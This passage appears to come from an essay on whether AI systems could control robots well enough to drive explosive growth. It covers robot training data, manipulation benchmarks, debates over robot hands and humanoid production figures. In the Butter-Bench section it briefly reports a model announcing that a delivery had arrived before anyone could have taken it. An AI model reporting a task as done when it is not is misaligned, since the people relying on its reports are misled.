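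A model trained this way also copies mistakes, and it may blend two good ways of doing something into a bad one. For π0.7, Ai and colleagues labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any errors. When the robot works, its instructions specify quality 5 and no mistakes. The labels make even failed attempts useful for training. When they added lower and lower quality recordings of laundry folding, the model trained with labels kept improving, while the one trained without them could get worse.

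Robots can also learn by trial and error, which lets them improve on the demonstrations. The robot attempts a task many times, and training reinforces whatever worked. Physical Intelligence introduced its version of this method in November 2025 and used it to train specialist models to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. π0.7 then learned from recordings of the specialist models performing these tasks. According to Ai and colleagues, π0.7 performed about as well as each specialist, and it folded more laundry and assembled more boxes per hour.

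### Moravec's paradox and the Humanoid Olympics

AI can solve olympiad mathematics, yet getting a robot to fold laundry takes a lot of effort. Tasks that are easy for people can be hard for machines, and vice versa, which roboticists call Moravec's paradox after Hans Moravec. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives the usual evolutionary explanation. Our ancestors had to handle objects every day but hardly ever had to calculate an integral, so we are extremely good at handling objects and don't notice how difficult it is.

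The paradox weakens one argument for premise 2, because how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI. The argument is that an AI able to do all remote work, which people find hard, could easily do something as simple as scrubbing a pan.

Physical Intelligence considers the paradox mainly a problem of missing data. Language models learned from text people wrote, but people don't write down how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan, because they already know how and few could explain it. If that is right, machines could learn physical skills as well as they learned language, given records of physical behaviour.

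In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, published in September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson set household chores for robots in five categories, each with a bronze, silver and gold task. He warned that laundry folding happens to suit current techniques, so a robot that can fold laundry can't necessarily do much else. He therefore chose tasks that are difficult in different ways. According to IEEE Spectrum, spraying a window takes a strong finger that can move independently, and making a peanut butter sandwich takes a grip firm enough to scoop and spread with a knife. Holson thought home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

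About three months later, Physical Intelligence had completed the gold task in three categories and the silver in the other two. Its robots went through a self-closing door, used a key and washed a greasy pan. Its gripper physically couldn't do the other two gold tasks because it was too wide for a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a tool. The company had further trained a model called π0.6 on each task, usually with less than nine hours of new recordings.

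On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through the tasks. These averages are more informative than the medals, because a video of one success looks the same whether a robot succeeds every time or half the time. The tasks were also not new to the robots, which had been trained on the recordings of each one.

The most relevant result for premise 2 is Physical Intelligence's comparison of two models trained on the same nine hours of demonstrations. The model with earlier robot experience succeeded about half the time. The other, an ordinary vision-language model that had learned from images and text but not from robots, failed every task and on average got only 9% of the way through. Its general knowledge plus the demonstrations was not enough. Physical Intelligence sells models with robot experience, so it has an interest in this result. A virtual worker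 would also be far more capable than an ordinary vision-language model and might learn much more from the same demonstrations.

### The shortage of robot data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model. By contrast, the largest set of teleoperated robot data reported by then covered about one year. Goldberg expects general-purpose robots eventually but doubts that they will come soon. He repeated his warning in a January 2026 interview with Jim Euchner, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*.

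Companies have since collected much more. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI, a data company, gathered over 100,000 hours of robot data, or about 11 years of recordings, in less than a year. At 11 years of data per year, collecting 100,000 years of data would take almost 9,000 years, or about 13 years if the pace doubled every year.

Simulated robots can practise much faster than real ones. Goldberg says that this works well for flying and walking, and robots have got better at moving around. SBS reported that two humanoids at a 2026 competition ran 100 metres in less than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58 seconds, though they had trouble braking. The previous year's winner took more than 20 seconds. Handling objects is harder to simulate because it depends on friction and on tiny changes in shape where surfaces touch. According to Goldberg, an error of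 less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. But building better simulators is largely a matter of physics and programming, so virtual workers could work on it.

Video is more plentiful. YouTube has about 35,000 years of it, and much of that shows people cooking, folding and stacking things. But flat video doesn't show exactly how their fingers moved, and Goldberg doesn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future. π0.7 partly avoids the problem by using an image generator, which learned from web images and videos, to draw what the scene should look like after each step. π0.7 then supplies the movements. The recordings π0.7 learned from included moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but never from a microwave to a fridge. When Ai and colleagues asked it to do that, the generated pictures were critical to its success.

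Goldberg proposes putting robots to work and recording what they do. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted over 100 million packages. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, and human operators help out. A fleet of 10,000 robots working around the clock would record 100,000 years of data in a decade. But robots have to be useful before anyone will run that many, so Goldberg suggests starting with narrow jobs and combining AI with conventional engineering until the robots are reliable enough to sell.

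The recordings also have to be varied. Removing the 20% of π0.7's data with the most diverse tasks hurt its performance on new tasks much more than removing a random 20%. Data from the places where robots will work seems especially useful. Physical Intelligence found that adding recordings from its partner Weave halved the number of times people had to intervene per load of laundry.

But robots may need less than 100,000 years of data. That is how much today's models learned from, and people learn to use their hands with a tiny fraction of it. Robot models also start with some of the knowledge they need, such as what a cup is, because they have already learned from pictures and text.

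How serious the gap is therefore depends on how a virtual worker learns. One that learns a new office job as efficiently as a person might need only modest practice with a robot. But an AI could also learn to do all remote work by being retrained on enormous amounts of data from every kind of job, and it could still need years of robot recordings.

### Language models in charge of a robot

A robot with perfect hands would still need something to decide what to do with them. Sharrock and colleagues at Andon Labs tested this decision-making separately by giving language models control of a small wheeled robot without arms. The models could tell it to drive, turn, take photographs, go to a point on a map or message people in the office, and the robot's ordinary software did the rest. The models' job was to deliver butter, and each of the six tried each task five times. Three people also did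 the tasks remotely with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

| Task | Average of the six models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until someone confirms taking the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
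| Plan a long route in short stages | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 27% | 40% | 100% |

Across all the tasks, people scored 95% and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 40%. Some failures had little to do with space or movement. Grok 4 sent a message that the butter had arrived, then returned the robot to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. Others were more physical. One model approached some stairs to photograph them as a warning and drove the robot off the edge. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60% at route planning, but Sharrock and colleagues thought the robot had drifted around the right corner by luck.

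Many of these are errors an office worker could make at a desk, such as not noticing that a colleague is away or not waiting for an answer. A virtual worker would by definition have overcome them. This supports Binder, at least for the planning part of robot control.

Special training for robots didn't seem to help. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a planning model tuned for physical tasks, scored 27%, well below Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the gap was only four successes, with 30 attempts each. The tuned model may also have been built on a smaller model. In a comparison by Google DeepMind (2026), Robotics-ER 1.5's successor beat Gemini 3.0 Flash, a fast general model, on four tests of physical reasoning.

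All the models in *Butter-Bench* date from 2025, and an experiment that Anthropic repeated suggests how quickly such results become outdated. *Project Fetch* (2025) randomly split eight Anthropic employees with little robotics experience into two teams of four and had them try to get robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. The teams first drove the dog with its own controller, then connected their computers to its sensors and wrote software to steer it, and finally tried to make it find and fetch the ball by itself.

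The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, Claude's team took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot dog. Some of the online advice about this was wrong, and the other team eventually needed a hint. The team without Claude wrote its control program faster, but the program was harder to use. The experiment compared only two teams on one day, so it can't establish the size of the advantage. Claude Opus 4.1, the model the team used, couldn't do the job alone because it couldn't get past connecting to the dog.

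Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 could do the work without the team. *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that it took an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds, over three trials, to do the four tasks both teams had completed. Claude's team had taken 181 minutes and the other team 361. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to a new task. Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve the model's robotics skills, so this is good evidence that general progress in AI carries over to some work with robots.

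Most of that work was programming, however, which a virtual worker can do on any definition. Opus 4.7 still did badly at the part most like operating a machine. It got the dog behind the ball but controlled it too poorly to bring the ball back. After some practice, people could do this with the controller, correcting the dog whenever the ball rolled off course. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that brought the ball back, and Ilie and colleagues think current models could do the same with more time and better tools. The experiment didn't cover low-level control, such as working out how the dog should move its legs.

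### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

A robot that has practised a task may still fail at it in a different room. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* called this the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity, since every home has different objects in different places. A virtual worker controlling robots would need to handle even more variety, because in factories and on building sites it would keep facing tasks that nobody had recorded.

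π0.7 made progress on this. Ai and colleagues report that it often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or on robots that had not done the task before. They admit that the distinction is blurred, because nobody can search such a large collection of recordings for everything that might have helped.

One trial closely resembles Binder's comparison of a person and an AI using unfamiliar controls. Physical Intelligence had recorded shirt folding mostly on small, light robots and never on a pair of heavy industrial arms. Ten of its best operators, with an average of 375 hours of teleoperation experience, tried to fold shirts with those arms for the first time. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, and the π0.7 model succeeded 80%. The model also changed its technique, gripping the cloth from straight above, whereas operators of the small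 robots had approached it at an angle.

π0.7 impressively matched experts on their first attempts, but this doesn't test the part of Binder's argument about learning. The operators would probably improve after an afternoon with the new arms, whereas π0.7 would need more training. Teleoperation also made the task harder for the operators, since people can fold a shirt by hand almost without fail.

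The model had more trouble loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. It made several false starts and didn't finish, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), but it did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company then used those spoken instructions to train a planner that could guide π0.7 in the person's place, without any new recordings of movements. After a long search of the training data, the company found only two of its own recordings that involved an air fryer, along with some from a public collection.

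A person can talk a robot through a task from home, so a virtual worker could do it too. This is an easier way for premise 2 to be true than the one Binder emphasises. The virtual worker wouldn't need motor skills of its own if it could direct a robot foundation model that already had enough basic skills to combine.

Google DeepMind is developing both a planning model and a movement model. The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026) describes a movement model that can control a humanoid with five-fingered hands. Hansen and Xu's planning model can coordinate several robots. Google DeepMind (2026) reports large improvements for a version that runs on the robot itself, in tests that included new scenes and instructions, but it has released that version only to trusted testers.

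Developers produced nearly all these figures themselves, usually on their own robots. That may start to change, because in October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a test version of its service, which lets customers train its models on their own recordings and run them on their own machines.

How much labour such robots save would depend on how reliable they are. Suppose a robot does one task a minute and each failure takes a person a minute to fix. At 90% success it fails six times an hour, so one person could look after about ten robots. At 70%, which is in the middle of π0.7's range for new tasks, it fails 18 times an hour, so one person could look after only about three. Such robots could save a great deal of labour, but the number of people available to help them would still limit the economy.

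### How long the learning would take

Premise 2 has no deadline, and the evidence points more to a delay than to permanent failure. Robots have learned difficult skills whenever engineers have supplied enough suitable data, and language models have become better at directing robots without much special training. Binder's estimate of hours to months is harder to support because it assumes that a virtual worker would learn from experience as efficiently as a person does, which no current model has been shown to do.

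A virtual worker could shorten the delay in other ways. Much of a robotics researcher's job can be done remotely, including building simulators, labelling recordings and finding training methods that need less data. The Anthropic experiments suggest that AI will be good at the programming involved. Companies are already collecting recordings, so part of the delay may have passed by the time a virtual worker arrives.

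The slowest part would probably be learning fine manipulation in places that nobody can simulate well. Robots have to practise there in real time, so the main way to gather experience faster is to use more of them.

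## Whether suitable robots exist or could be designed quickly

Premise 3 is that suitable robot bodies already exist, or that engineers could design them quickly with help from virtual workers. The body matters because practice can't overcome some hardware limits. For example, Physical Intelligence's robot couldn't turn a shirt sleeve the right way out because its gripper was too wide to fit inside.

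Robots would need a narrower range of skills to produce explosive growth than to replace every manual worker. Explosive growth requires only machines that can build more machines, while replacing every manual worker would also require robots that can cut hair, lift patients and fillet fish.

### The work needed to build more robots

Binder estimated what that work consists of from US input-output tables, which are government statistics on what each industry buys from every other. He assumed that robots and computer chips replace all the workers but production methods otherwise stay the same. He then calculated how large each industry would be in an economy that existed only to make more robots and chips, along with the steel, electricity, buildings and tools they require. In his calculation, this economy consists mostly of construction, machinery, electrical equipment, computers and other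 heavy industry, and excludes jobs such as waiting tables, babysitting and teaching because making robots doesn't require them.

Next he broke the occupations in those industries into work activities using O*NET, the database Barnett used to estimate how much work is remote. He weighted each activity by the number of people who do it and sorted the activities by what a machine would need in order to do them.

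| Kind of work | Share of labour | What could replace the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work, and work that an automated economy would not need | about 53% | a virtual worker, or nothing |
| Operating vehicles and machines | 6% | extra sensors, with an AI at the controls |
| Inspection and measurement | 8% | instruments, cameras and drones |
| Manual work in factories | about 16.5% | robot arms, grippers and mobile robots |
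| Manual work outdoors | about 10.5% | construction machines with arms and tools |
| Maintenance, repair and installation | about 6% | general-purpose robots, perhaps humanoid |

More than half of the labour therefore needs no robot. The remote part is mostly record-keeping, paperwork and coordination. Driverless machines already do some of the operating work, such as hauling ore in mines and digging on a few building sites. Most inspection only needs instruments in the right places. The remaining 33% is work that people do by moving around and using their hands.

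These percentages measure how much labour each activity takes now, not how much output depends on it. A chip factory that can't replace a failed pump has to stop, however little of its labour normally goes into replacing pumps. The tables also describe American industry. Manufacturers often do fiddly assembly in lower-wage countries, so the share of dexterous work may be somewhat higher worldwide.

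### What existing machines can do

Factories are the easiest place for robots because engineers control the building, the lighting and the order in which parts arrive. But programming and installing an industrial arm often costs several times as much as the arm, so companies use these arms mainly for tasks that repeat thousands of times with little variation.

An AI that could see the work and adjust to it would make the same arms useful for much smaller jobs. Binder also expects an AI to recognise jams and direct the arm to clear them. Today someone has to be nearby to do this, because even a process that works 99.9% of the time fails on one part in a thousand.

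Some factory work needs more dexterity, such as picking loose parts out of a bin or packing objects of different shapes. Recordings show that robots with simple grippers can do many such tasks when a person controls them remotely. Specialised machines already handle other difficult steps. Automatic screwdrivers, for example, can detect a crossed thread from how the screw resists turning. People mostly feed these machines and position the parts, which is coarser work that a gripper could probably do.

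The main exception is the wire harness, a bundle of cables that connects the electrical parts of a car or other machine. Machines can cut, strip, splice and tape the wires, but none lays out a complete harness. The cables bend unpredictably, and harnesses come in so many versions that people in low-wage countries have remained cheaper than automation.

On construction sites, excavators, concrete pumps and cranes do most of the heavy work, but people still join buried pipes, tie steel reinforcing bars, and catch and bolt beams hanging from a crane. Binder imagines a small demolition robot with interchangeable tools for the groundwork, and a boom lift with robot arms instead of a basket for work high up. He thinks nobody sells a general construction robot because it would be useless without an AI to control it.

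That is a good explanation for why such robots don't exist, but it also means nobody has tested one through a winter of mud and dust. Binder says the rigorous approach would be to grade each construction task by how hard it is to automate, which he has not done. He argues instead that the pieces are large, the work is coarse and machines can supply the force. This makes the engineering look feasible, but it's weaker evidence than a working machine.

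Maintenance and repair are harder still, because breakdowns vary and the broken part is often behind something else. A virtual worker could do the diagnosis, which is much of the skill, but a robot would have to reach the part and replace it. A humanoid body is attractive here because it could use the ladders, hatches and tools that people use.

Remote operators have used existing humanoids to load a dishwasher and fold laundry, though slowly. This shows what the bodies can do, even if an AI can't yet control them as well. But the demonstrations involve hardly any heavy or forceful work. Binder thinks this is because companies are designing humanoids for homes, where safety matters more than strength, and points out that some industrial arms can lift 2,300 kg.

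Building a strong robot hand is a different problem from building a strong arm that is bolted to the floor. According to figures quoted in Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, an average man can lift at least 20 kg with each hand. The hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 could carry 9 kg, and the Shadow Dexterous Hand, known for its fine control, only 4 kg.

Binder guesses that if companies had to automate every task today, they would fail at a few per cent of them. He expects the hardest to be work done by feel in places nobody can see, laying out floppy things, and the most dexterous handling. A larger share would be possible but awkward to automate.

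### Brooks on touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks is much less hopeful about robot hands. Brooks has developed robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots. He therefore competes with humanoid companies for investment, but also has unusually long experience of selling robots to factories.

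He argues that human dexterity depends on touch. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some detect the vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it. Muscles and tendons also sense how hard the hand is pushing. By comparison, Inference Magazine mentions one robot hand with 17 touch sensors and another with 94.

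Brooks illustrates the difference with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, with her fingertips numbed by an anaesthetic, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, struggles to turn it the right way round and takes about four times as long. She can still feel forces through her muscles and the rest of her hand, which many robots can't do.

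Brooks thinks robot companies are also collecting the wrong data, so better sensors alone wouldn't satisfy him. Machine learning succeeded with speech, pictures and text after engineers had spent decades finding ways to record them and keep the information that matters to people. For example, a telephone call can leave out much of the original sound and still be easy to understand. Nobody has an equivalent way to record touch and play it back. When Brooks wrote, Figure and Tesla planned to train their humanoids largely on video of people working. He argues that collecting more recordings won't supply information about touch if the recordings don't capture it.

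Some researchers are trying to record touch data. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT built a robot hand with touch sensors that a person wears alongside their own hand and controls with their fingers. The wearer feels some of the forces on the robot hand's joints while a computer records what the sensors detect. Agrawal told Quanta Magazine (2026) that to make robots that work like humans, "we have to master physics".

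Brooks says that nobody has made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s. Koetsier's *These Robot Hands Can Literally Make You An Egg Scramble Breakfast* describes a newer hand that cracks eggs and wraps tape around wires, supposedly without human control. But it also quotes Tyler Habowski, a co-founder of the rival company Kyber Labs, who says that no robot hands are doing routine work. Habowski has reason to criticise competitors, but his claim also counts against his own company's hands.

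In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He could well be right, but premise 3 could still be true, because robots less dexterous than people might still be good enough to build a factory.

Part of Brooks's case has weakened since his 2025 essay. Brooks cited Holson's household challenges as examples of what robots could not do. Physical Intelligence's robots have since done most of them, though unreliably, with cameras and simple grippers, so the tasks can evidently be done without a sense of touch. A roboticist interviewed by Scientific American said that a robot can judge force by watching its rubber fingers bend or a knife press into bread, and that this worked "way better than I expected".

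A camera can replace touch in this way only if it can see the contact. When a mechanic reaches behind a panel to find a loose connector, the hand often blocks the view. A small camera on the gripper might help, but Brooks's argument still seems strong for tasks like this.

### How far people and machines can manage without good hands

Binder accepts that robot hands are worse than human hands but thinks this matters little for production. He points to amputees who farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers, a cable to open or close them and no sense of touch. If people can do skilled work with a hook, an intelligent machine should be able to do a great deal with a gripper.

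The comparison is persuasive for holding a tool, moving a box or steadying a piece of metal. It is less persuasive for work done by feel, because the wearer can sense some of the grip through the pull of the cable, and many wearers also have a natural hand for the difficult parts. Johansson's experiment also supports both sides, because the woman with numb fingertips did eventually light the match. A robot that also took four times as long as a person could do in 24 hours what the person did in six, which might be acceptable for a cheap machine. But Brooks thinks that current training methods won't enable humanoids to learn such tasks at all, and he told a reader that his objection isn't about speed.

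A robot often doesn't need a hand to use a tool. An engineer can bolt a drill to a robot arm and connect its switch to the controls, so nothing has to grip the drill or pull its trigger. The same approach works for welding, grinding, cutting and driving screws. For jobs that need several tools, factories already use arms with interchangeable ones. Mounting tools helps little when the parts themselves are hard to handle, such as a cable that has to be threaded through a wall.

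Designers can also change the parts to make them easier for robots to handle. Metal pins can align two modules, and a robot can then join them by pushing a connector straight in. Builders can assemble and test a whole electrical room in a factory, then deliver it to the site in one piece. If a component fails, a robot can pull out the module that contains it and take it to a workbench with good light and clear access. Aircraft mechanics and data-centre technicians already replace many parts this way.

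Brooks disagrees with Binder less than he first appears to, because he mainly disputes the claim that a humanoid could take over a person's job with nothing else changed. When a reader mentioned people who live well without touch, Brooks answered that many people without arms also live well, but can't do factory jobs "without restructuring them". He expects many robots in fifteen years, with wheels, suction cups and different numbers of arms, and jokes that people will still call them humanoids. Lee is also pessimistic about humanoids, but in his discussion with Cotra, he agreed that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could probably do most tasks if the world's machines had bigger knobs.

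The answer therefore depends mainly on how much equipment would have to change. In new factories, mounted tools and better layouts could replace most manual work, with wire harnesses the clearest exception. They should also help with construction, especially if builders repeat a few standard designs, though someone would still have to develop the machines. They help least with repairing existing power stations, refineries and chip factories. That equipment is built for human hands, and the economy would depend on it for years while new plants were being built.

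People could do the remaining work in the meantime. Binder calculates that if one task in 20 still needed a person, production could grow 20-fold before the economy needed more workers, because everyone released from the other 19 could do that one. If output doubled every year, it would reach that point after

$$\log_2 20 \approx 4.3 \text{ years}$$

In practice the limit would come sooner, since not everyone would move to those jobs. Lee adds that the tasks that need a person are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile occasionally needs human hands, someone has to be at the mine, so an unemployed accountant in Ohio couldn't do the work from home.

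People could move between jobs more easily if AI directed their work. A former accountant wearing a camera and an earpiece could follow step-by-step instructions for replacing a pump, while the AI supplied the mechanic's knowledge. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) argues that directing workers in this way could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. The worker would still need enough dexterity for the job, and beginners usually weld badly even with excellent advice. But the main difficulty in many repairs is knowing what to do.

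### How much virtual workers would speed up development

Human help would give engineers a few years to design better robots. Whether that is enough depends on how much of the development can happen on a computer. Virtual workers could quickly draw parts, write control software and compare thousands of designs, but someone would still have to build and test prototypes.

Suppose physical building and testing take up a share $f$ of development time, and virtual workers make everything else $k$ times faster. If the steps happen one after another, development as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

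$$S = \frac{1}{f + \dfrac{1-f}{k}}$$

If $f$ is 40% and $k$ is 20, the result is

$$S = \frac{1}{0.4 + \dfrac{0.6}{20}} = \frac{1}{0.43} \approx 2.3$$

A robot that would have taken five years to develop then takes about 26 months. Building and testing still take 24 months, but the design work takes less than two months instead of three years. Making the virtual workers even faster would barely help, because even if design took no time, development would be only 2.5 times as fast as before.

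Reducing the physical part helps much more. If engineers test several prototypes at once and thereby halve the time for building and testing, the calculation becomes

$$S = \frac{1}{0.2 + 0.03} \approx 4.3$$

and the same robot takes about 14 months. The 40% is only an illustration, and the true share surely differs between a new gripper and a new kind of artificial muscle. The table shows how much the answer depends on it.

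| Share of time spent on physical building and testing | Speed-up if the rest is 20 times faster | Speed-up if the physical part also takes half as long |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.2 times | 7.1 times |
| 40% | 2.3 times | 4.3 times |
| 60% | 1.6 times | 3.1 times |
| 80% | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |

Virtual workers would make parallel testing more attractive, because designing ten versions of a robot joint would cost little more than designing one. Suppose each version needs a month of hard use to reveal its weaknesses. Testing ten versions one after another would take ten months. A team could instead test five together, learn from the failures and then test five improved versions, which would take two months. The team would need more workshops and test rigs, and would have fewer chances to learn from one version before designing the next. It also couldn't find out in a month what wears out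 after a year, unless it could speed up the wear with heat or heavier loads.

Simulation could replace some of the tests. Engineers already calculate the stress on a metal part or the heat from a motor before building either. Wear, friction and soft materials are harder to predict. Inference Magazine gives the example of a touch-sensitive skin for robots. An AI could suggest where to put the sensors and how to run the wiring, but a simulation would be an imperfect substitute for testing the skin through a month of intense use. Even with better simulators, engineers would need measurements from real materials to check the results.

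ARIA, a British research funding agency, is supporting the skin and several other inventions, including artificial muscles that contract when a current runs through them and magnetic replacements for gearboxes. All of them need experiments with new materials, so Inference Magazine expects very capable AI to reduce the number of prototypes needed, but not to zero.

Projects like these may take longer than ordinary product development. Brooks writes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026) that new research ideas usually take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. That would fall to about four to nine years if virtual workers made the research 2.3 times faster, and to about two to five years if they made it 4.3 times faster. A completely new sense of touch for robots might therefore arrive too late for an economy that would run short of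 human physical labor after four years. But some of the research is already under way, so part of that time has passed.

Past progress may also be a poor guide because companies had little reason to invest in sophisticated hands when no AI could control them. In her discussion with Lee, Cotra said she would like to know whether a company could build a great hand for $100 million, or whether nobody knows how. If the main obstacle has been lack of demand, a virtual worker that could operate such a hand would quickly remove it.

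Binder thinks most of the remaining work is engineering that can continue while factories make the first robots. An AI controlling a robot could report exactly where it had trouble, and designers could correct the next version. Binder's view seems right for construction machines and specialised grippers, which mostly combine parts that companies can already buy. But an artificial hand that can find a connector by touch may require new research.

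### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Running a factory takes knowledge as well as good robots. Much of what experienced workers know is tacit, such as which noise from a machine means a bearing is about to fail. In his discussion with Cotra, Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left behind all the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the chip factories running again, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like the exact settings that prevent a problem on one particular machine.

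Cotra answered that companies would already have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge, because automating those workers' tasks would be profitable. She added that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by reading textbooks, trying things and learning from its mistakes.

Lee questioned whether automating chip factories further would be very profitable, since chip companies have probably automated most of the routine tasks already and replacing the remaining workers might not make a factory run much faster. Cotra replied that the larger gain would come from building more factories, since demand for AI chips was already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable and suggested that the difficulty of passing on Taiwanese expertise might be holding them back in America. If so, there is a very strong incentive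 to teach that expertise to an AI, because TSMC has to train new staff for every factory but could copy a trained AI.

The incentive is weaker for the thousands of companies that supply chip factories with valves, chemicals and spare parts. Clara Collier, who moderated the discussion, asked who would bother to train an AI for each of their jobs. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do them, just as language models learned to write essays and answer history questions from the same broad training. Binder adds that an AI able to do all remote work must already be good at picking up unwritten knowledge, because office jobs require a lot of it.

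Lee's example also assumes harder conditions than the growth argument does. He and Cotra were discussing whether AI could survive without people, so he had to remove all the experts at once. In an economy that was automating its factories, the experts would still be at work. They could wear cameras, explain what they were doing and correct the AI's mistakes, although some might be reluctant to train their replacement.

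Their help would matter most where experiments are slow. A chip takes weeks or months to pass through a factory, so an AI could find the right settings for a machine much faster by asking the technician than by guessing and waiting for the results. A robot designer faces the same delay when waiting for a prototype to wear out.

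## How fast robots could be built in large numbers

Premise 4 is that once suitable robots exist, industry can build them in large numbers within a few years. Companies already make tens of millions of simple robots a year, but very few general-purpose robots that might take over varied manual work. The dispute is mostly about how long it would take to multiply the output of general-purpose robots by several thousand.

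### Current production and prices

Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots of each kind companies made in 2025 and how fast output had been doubling.

| Kind of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

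They distrust the humanoid trend because the numbers are small and most buyers have wanted the robots for research or marketing. Still, growth has almost kept to the trend. The market research company Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 and expected more than 50,000 for the full year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports another 16,000 in the third quarter. If the year ends at 50,000, output will have roughly tripled in a year, doubling every seven or eight months.

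The rival firm Smart Analytics Global counted only 19,100 humanoid shipments in the first half, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). It expects about 60,000 for the year and half a million in 2030, which would mean shipments doubling roughly every 16 months. Such counts depend on what qualifies as a humanoid. The Chinese company Unitree objects to its competitor Agibot counting wheeled robots with human-shaped torsos, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026).

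Few of these robots do the kind of work premise 4 is about. By Counterpoint's count, 34% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, 27% into research and data collection, 13% into manufacturing and 5% into logistics. In December Counterpoint still described factory and warehouse deployments as proofs of concept, while much of the growth came from places like theme parks and shops.

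Ordinary industrial robots do useful work in far larger numbers. About 5 million are in use, and factories installed over 600,000 in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029 (ABC Color, *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo*, 2026). Installations would then grow by about 7% a year, so this industry isn't yet preparing for explosive growth.

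Humanoids have become fairly cheap. According to Binder, Unitree's child-sized G1 costs about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. Agibot took in about $300 million in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That works out to at most about $31,000 in revenue per robot.

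Prices would probably fall further. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, assumes that each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%, as it did for solar panels. After eleven doublings, a $31,000 robot would cost

$$31{,}000 \times 0.8^{11} \approx \$2{,}700$$

In other industries the cut has ranged from 5% to 40%. At 5%, the same robot would still cost about $17,600. Robots that could replace most factory workers may also cost more than the cheap ones with weak hands.

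### What companies promised

Tesla planned to make 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. By September 2026 it was building several hundred a week, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026), which also cites a report of hands that broke and suppliers that couldn't keep up. At 500 a week, Tesla would need almost two years to build 50,000 robots.

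In October Tesla announced its first production-quality robots, and Elon Musk set a new target of 20,000 a week by the end of 2027 (ETV Bharat, *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week*, 2026). To reach that from 500 a week, Tesla would have to double output about every three months. It has put off deliveries to customers until late 2027, citing problems with the robots' hands, durability and AI (Lambert, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, 2026).

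Agility Robotics expected to ship "hundreds" of its Digit robots in 2025, although it said its factory could build over 10,000 a year. Denain and Rivière estimated that the factory actually built 150 to 500 a year.

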